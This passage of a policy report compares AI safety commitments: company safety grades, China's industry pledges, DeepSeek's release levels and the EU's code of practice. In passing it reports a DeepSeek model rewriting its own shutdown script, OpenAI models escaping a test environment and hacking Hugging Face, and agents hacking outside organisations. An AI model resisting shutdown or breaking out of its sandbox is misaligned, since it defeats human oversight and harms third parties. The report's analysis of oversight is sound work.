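| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
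| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety was the weakest category, with six of the nine companies failing. It covers a company's strategy for preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, its monitoring and control of its own models, and its support for safety research. The reviewers acknowledged work on understanding models' internal workings and reading their written reasoning, but objected that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A low grade partly reflects the state of the science, because nobody has a proven method of controlling highly advanced AI.

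The overall grades cover more than the frameworks, including privacy, military use of AI and protection for whistleblowers. The grades in the framework category aren't based only on published documents either. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- there without having published a framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from broad agreement or from a split between high and low grades.

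The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several prominent reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Some indicators also reflect its priorities, since companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A panel less worried about these risks might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. The finding that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally depends much less on the panel's views, because both versions of the company's policy are public.

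Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts like its own. It argued that businesses that download its open-weight models can add safety controls suited to their needs, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

This objection has some merit. One indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning, further training that can remove them. A developer has far less control over this once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, explain who makes its decisions and protect whistleblowers, and Mistral failed in those areas too. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models and scored slightly higher overall.

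## China's AI safety commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese firms before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and others that had made no such promise abroad signed the domestic commitments. A revised version followed in July 2025, with seven commitments instead of six.

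### The bodies behind the commitments

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. CAICT also tests AI models, helps write technical standards and advises the government, so the organisation that collects the companies' promises also helps shape the rules those companies may later face.

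The July 2025 version was issued under the name of a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders had announced alongside the Paris summit that February. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and does not itself test models. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. CAICT continued to lead the work on the commitments.

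### What "voluntary" means in China

Like the White House and Seoul pledges, the commitments are voluntary, since no law requires a Chinese company to sign and they contain no penalties. Governments invited companies to make those pledges too, but a Chinese company probably finds it harder to refuse a request from a think tank that belongs to the ministry overseeing its industry. Two of the 17 signatories, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, are part of state-owned groups. A signature is therefore fairly weak evidence that a company's managers are worried about AI risk.

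The same ties to government may give the promises more weight once companies make them. Singer points out that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect new pledges to lead to binding rules have reason to prepare, but also to prefer vague wording.

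Binding rules already cover some of the same issues. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues write that providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A recommended national standard issued in April 2025 adds detailed criteria for 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes.

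A company that tests its chatbot to satisfy the regulator has therefore already done part of what the alliance asks. The overlap is larger because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Paul Triolo, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), notes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to losing control of AI. A team that mostly filters political content could plausibly count as the safety team that signatories promise to set up. The commitments go furthest beyond the law on dangerous capabilities, open-source releases and disclosure to the public.

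### The texts of 2024 and 2025

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had six points. In the official English version of the July 2025 text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, companies promise to:

1. appoint a safety leader and specialist teams, define "realistic security and safety risk baselines", take appropriate precautions with open-source releases, and manage risks throughout a model's life;
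2. red-team models before releasing or updating them, and test large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law;
3. protect training data from poisoning (tampering that corrupts what a model learns), and encrypt and restrict access to business and user data;
4. monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for weaknesses and prepare for emergencies;
5. disclose their safety practices and each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and possible risks;
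6. carry out frontier safety research, assess how people could misuse AI in frontier fields, and prevent such misuse in high-risk scenarios;
7. take part in international discussions, share experience of managing risks, and offer public education and training to help bridge "the global intelligence divide".

The first five points are nearly the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions, but the sixth is different. In 2024 it covered AI agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), including possible "uncontrollable elements" in them. The 2025 version concentrates on misuse and drops these examples, which included the text's only direct reference to AI that people might be unable to control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, notes that the revision puts slightly more emphasis on frontier risks without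 defining them.

Apart from small differences in wording, the English and Chinese versions of the 2025 text make the same promises. In the English version, self-discipline is a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers to the trust of society. The Chinese version of the seventh commitment, on helping to bridge the intelligence divide, also omits the word "global". The drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind for the English version.

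### Clause by clause against Seoul

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Appoint a safety leader and specialist teams |
| Testing | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Red-team before each release or update; manage risks across a model's life |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no definition |
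| Halt clause | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below the threshold | None |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit; explain the role of outsiders | Disclose safety practices and models' capabilities, limitations and risks; no deadline |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data, business secrets and infrastructure |
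| Open-source models | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Wider benefits | Part of a list of existing best practices | Public education, training and narrowing the gap between countries |

Singer found that some wording in the 2024 text was identical to that of the Seoul commitments and concluded that they had probably inspired it directly. He sees this as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic project shortly before joining an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

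The Chinese commitments are closer in substance to the White House commitments of 2023 than to the Seoul pledge. Most of what they share with the Seoul pledge comes from the White House commitments, and they include none of what Seoul added: risk thresholds, a published safety framework, and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds.

The difference between a baseline and a threshold matters most when a test goes badly, such as when it suggests that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Under the Seoul pledge, release depends on the remaining risk. The Chinese text requires the company to test the model, disclose possible risks and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it does not link the test result to the decision on release. It also does not define a high-risk scenario or require any particular step, so it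 would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise to "prevent" misuse, even though that promise is strict if taken literally.

Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it supported AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible for an industry-wide pledge backed by a ministry, but it can't be a complete explanation, because a state-backed laboratory published detailed red lines only seven months later.

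The promise on open-source models addresses a gap in the Seoul text. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a company can't filter requests to a copy that runs on someone else's computer. But each company decides which precautions are appropriate, just as each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds.

### The second round of signatures

Five more companies signed in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun are among China's leading developers but were not among the original 17 signatories or the five additions.

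Concordia AI describes the five newcomers on the commitments' website as joining the original 17 signatories, which would include DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Both could be right if the website keeps a running list and DeepSeek did not renew its promise in July. Neither reports that DeepSeek withdrew its 2024 signature, so its absence is weak evidence that it rejected the commitments.

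In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate agent-safety commitments under the alliance's leadership, restoring a subject that the July 2025 text had dropped. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions them as part of a broader response to the risks of agents. That spring, several Chinese agencies issued warnings because an agent called OpenClaw was spreading rapidly. One risk was that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing the security of their services.

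### What CAICT has disclosed and tested

CAICT followed up on the first round more actively than the White House did after 2023. It asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used to test models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks when it encouraged companies to share how they evaluate risk.

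The public saw little of the result. By July 2025 the commitments' website had short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and not detailed enough to show what individual companies did. CAICT may know much more than it has published, but outsiders can't use these summaries to check whether a company such as Baidu has kept a particular promise.

CAICT's tests could serve as a second check. In a November 2025 report, it evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. Its concerns included how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. In February 2026 it released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and agent safety. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users'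 own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

This testing has several weaknesses as a check on the commitments. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark. Participation is also voluntary, so a firm that expects to do badly can stay away. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies register their models for assessment and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reported in July 2026 that the authorities had begun building another benchmark, aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers.

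Chinese AI companies publish very little about their safety tests. A China Economic Review article, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), reports on a study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, nine of which had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

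These figures do not measure compliance with the commitments, because they include models from before December 2024 and models from Moonshot and StepFun, which were not on the list of signatories. The fifth commitment also requires companies to disclose a model's limitations and possible risks, not its test scores. A fairer count would be limited to models that signatories released after signing, and to the information they promised to disclose. The missing disclosures are still a serious problem, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether companies did the red-teaming that the second commitment requires. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills without publishing the results.

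### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers much of what the commitments leave out. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that builds and evaluates models, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a template for other developers. It addresses manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and AI assistance with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

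The framework sets two limits for these dangers. A yellow line is an early warning. As a model approaches it, the developer should strengthen protections and add oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework recommends testing for this with existing question sets on dangerous knowledge and laboratory work. It also recommends that developers extrapolate from smaller models to predict a model's abilities before training it, and that they keep monitoring the model after release.

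This is much closer to the Seoul pledge's idea of a safety framework than the companies' own commitments. It also has similar weaknesses. Anthropic's experience shows that quick biology tests are better at flagging possible danger than at proving that a model has crossed a red line.

The two organisations also used the framework to analyse 18 Chinese and foreign models and published the results. According to AI Frontiers, the Shanghai laboratory ran its evaluations with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the work as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging on risks and methods.

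However, no company has to adopt the framework, and Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so rivals might be reluctant to give it their unreleased ones. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, tests Chinese models and is one of the main English-language sources on how well China's commitments are working. Its reporting is detailed and often critical, but it isn't a neutral judge of the framework.

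### Convergence or compliance for show

Observers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 formed quite different impressions of Chinese safety work. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection as Triolo, found that leading developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. His contacts said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Misuse of AI for weapons received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities.

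Triolo saw a major change since the previous year. Xi Jinping addressed AI safety in his speech, and Triolo thought that China's laboratories, universities and standards bodies were becoming a potentially important counterpart to foreign safety institutes. His account and Graylin's conflict less than they first seem to, because Graylin was mainly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo concentrated on research institutes. Chinese evaluators have moved closer to their foreign counterparts than Chinese developers have.

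Other evidence from 2026 fits this interpretation. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI published the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July. Many of the groups doing this research are at universities. Tests of the models themselves were less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

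The argument that companies comply mainly for show is based on what they have not published. All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge also signed the domestic commitments, but none had published a safety framework by December 2025. Some Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. That might explain why they test less, but not why they haven't published a framework, since doing so takes almost no computing power.

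Singer, Elmgren and Guest add that the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a role in international discussions. Joint statements and conference panels are therefore weak evidence of what companies do at home. The commitments still have some value, because several of the experts involved appear to be genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and have gained a platform.

Critics also object to what Chinese officials count as safety. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the Chinese human rights group HRIC, cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. On this view, a company could take its obligations seriously and still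 do little about the dangers the Seoul pledge was meant to address. Similar wording in two documents is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than similar tests or release decisions.

### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

The best evidence of convergence by a company came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the summary refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai AI Lab framework.

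DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each of the four areas. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Model's ability in the area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
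| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus a written internal record showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

If DeepSeek judges the risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. Approval for its website and paid service is separate from approval for open weights, so a model may qualify for one but not the other. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company must test models intended for open release without its online service's filters, because users who download the weights won't have them. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

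These rules go well beyond the commitments DeepSeek signed in 2024 because they tie release decisions to test results. They also make the vague promise of "appropriate" measures for open-source models much more specific. But the levels depend on what other developers have already released. If a rival published an open-weight model with dangerous hacking skills, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that would previously have been L2 for cyberattacks could become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem.

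DeepSeek's staff will make most of the decisions. The ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, security, law and product development, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. The record of the safety margin is internal. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) questions whether companies will strictly follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, that conflict would be sharpest at L3, where it would have to withhold the weights of one of its best models after building its reputation on releasing weights openly.

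## The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, a law adopted in 2024. The Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the code, and stricter ones on providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, which should mean less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving it by other means.

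A company that breaks its Seoul pledge risks bad publicity. Ignoring part of the EU code is not in itself illegal, but a signatory that did so would have to persuade the Commission that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way, and could be fined if it failed. Following the code doesn't rule out a fine either, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

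### Drafting and the three chapters

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation to accompany the Seoul pledge, were responsible for the chapter on safety and security. The experts worked for nine months. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports nearly 1,000 participants in the wider process. After three drafts and a missed deadline in May, the code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

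The first two chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form about each model, covering subjects such as its design, training data and energy use. It keeps the form up to date and gives relevant parts to businesses that build products on the model. On request, it provides more to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

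The copyright chapter covers providers' duty to have a copyright policy and to identify and respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their work (European Commission, 2026). Signatories promise not to get around paywalls when collecting web data, to avoid known piracy sites and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected work. They also name a contact for complaints. The Act separately requires a public summary of training data, which companies must provide whether or not they sign the code.

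The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Under the Act, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers needed a way to identify these models before they caused harm, and they chose the amount of computing used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

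For a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That required about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the threshold. A version with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall below it. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, to help decide whether something counts as a general-purpose model, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

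A fixed compute threshold avoids the uncertainty in the White House commitments of 2023, whose coverage depended on how a model compared with others. A company can estimate how much computing power a model will use before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. But computing power doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one could have similar abilities and stay well below the threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate other models as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Providers of models above the threshold can also argue that their models do not pose systemic risk.

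### The safety and security chapter, step by step

The ten commitments in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' (2025) chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* draw heavily on the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market or in use. The company specifies when during development it will run quick checks, which levels of risk it will accept and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which is less than the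 Seoul pledge required.

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and public health, and decide whether they are systemic. For each systemic risk, it then develops scenarios of how the harm could occur.

To decide what risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model hasn't reached. The company estimates how close its model is to that tier and leaves a margin for error.

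A signatory may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again. This halt clause is much like the one agreed at Seoul. In both, the company decides which risks are acceptable, but under the code a regulator sees its reasoning and can challenge it.

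**Testing and outside evaluators.** The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. It must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. A company could exploit this second exception by offering terms that few evaluators would accept, but it would have to treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when it judged the risk.

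Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to protect model weights from, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. Anthropic had narrowed its own standard on insiders two months before the code appeared. The security commitment ends once a company publishes a model's weights. It also exempts any model less capable than an existing open-weight model. One developer's release can therefore lower the requirements for others, as with DeepSeek's release levels.

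The Code asks a company to send the AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The Code also asks for updates to the report at least every six months for the company's most capable models.

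Another commitment requires companies to decide which staff oversee risks, which own them, which support and monitor the work, and which provide assurance that it is effective. Because the code gives limited detail on this, the European Commission published a legal analysis with a checklist in October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

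**Serious incidents.** The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

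If the incident continues, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral were also among the 21, and none of the large companies that joined in 2025 had left. No Chinese developer was on the list.

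xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would seriously harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It must still comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, and the Commission expects it to demonstrate this by "alternative adequate means".

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the text created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported that Meta had accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026, but it contains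 none of the duties on systemic risk.

Signing has practical advantages. The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since Meta declined, but a company that refuses has to make its own case for compliance and can expect more questions.

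### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained its powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page on the change, it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

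The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, left these dates unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendments became law, pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The original Act already gave older models longer to comply. Those released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

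The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's practices with its staff. It had held these throughout the first year and expected to intensify them. It first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected models from theft by people or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

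Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so not receiving one was not necessarily a sign of approval or leniency. Companies must answer a formal request and can face a fine if they ignore a second one.

The requests followed several security incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped to write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about timing. The code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches,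 partly so that regulators don't have to rely on the news to learn of them.

By October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The Act generally applies to models that a company puts on the market, and it has an exemption for research and testing before that point. However, the Commission considers in its guidelines that a model's life, and with it the provider's duties, begins with the main training run.

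The code covers unreleased models more clearly than the Act does, since signatories agree to manage risks during development. But this may not help the Commission much, because it can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the Act applies only to released models, a signatory's promises about unreleased ones are voluntary, with no legal duty behind them. That reading would also exclude testing, when developers first discover what a new model can do.

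In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These are requests for information, not findings that either company broke the law. In an open letter that month, campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

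### Does the code demand too much or too little?

Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is easiest to assess by comparing the two:

| What the Act requires | What the code asks of signatories |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Normally use independent outside evaluators as well |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a framework with risk tiers, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
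| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Set a security goal that names the expected attackers |

The items on the right are more specific than the Act, and some, such as outside evaluation, are not in its list of duties. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the drafters' reply that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". This is legally correct, because a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. Meta has a better argument about practice, because if regulators get used to judging "adequate" security or "undue" delay by what signatories do, the code will influence what they expect from companies that don't sign.

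Yet the burden wouldn't obviously be lighter without the code. A company would have to guess how many days count as undue delay, and might not learn that it had guessed wrong until the Commission opened a case. The leading developers were also already doing much of this work under their own frameworks. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI presented its existing safety, security and transparency work as consistent with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

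Critics on the other side argued that the drafters had conceded too much. The third draft, in March 2025, had one list of compulsory risks and another of risks that companies only had to consider, which included several threats to fundamental rights and democracy. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made optional what they had intended to be mandatory. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process, objecting that the text did too little to protect access to reliable information.

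The final version answers part of this criticism by requiring signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They can conclude that such a risk is not systemic, but must always treat the four named risks as systemic. A company therefore has to analyse whether its model could help with a biological weapon, but has more freedom to decide that discrimination or damage to elections needs no further work. There is a reasonable case for concentrating the most expensive tests on the worst outcomes, though this approach leaves the company to make the first judgement about every other risk.

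The open letter of November 2026 points to a more serious weakness, which is that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. A company that understated its computing power could avoid the safety duties altogether, and the AI Office would need its own means of detecting this. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) notes that in July the Commission adopted procedural rules for evaluating models itself, including how to get access to them, so it has a legal route to check such declarations.

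It may not have enough people, however. The enforcement team it launched on 31 July had 38 members (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A Pour Demain study cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its figure is not a neutral estimate. Even so, 38 people is a small team for checking the security, test results and incident reports of the world's largest AI companies.

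## Codes and pledges from Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India

Unlike the EU, none of these six countries attached its code to a statute that a regulator can enforce. Most also wrote for a much wider audience than frontier developers, including banks, shops and public bodies that buy and use AI systems. By contrast, several leading developers signed India's pledge of February 2026, but it contains no promise about severe risks.

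### Canada and Japan

Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). Organisations that develop general-purpose generative systems or manage their operation can sign it. They commit to six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness (a system should work as intended and withstand attacks). According to First Reference, a Canadian compliance publisher, the code lists risks to health and safety, amplified bias and wider harm to society.

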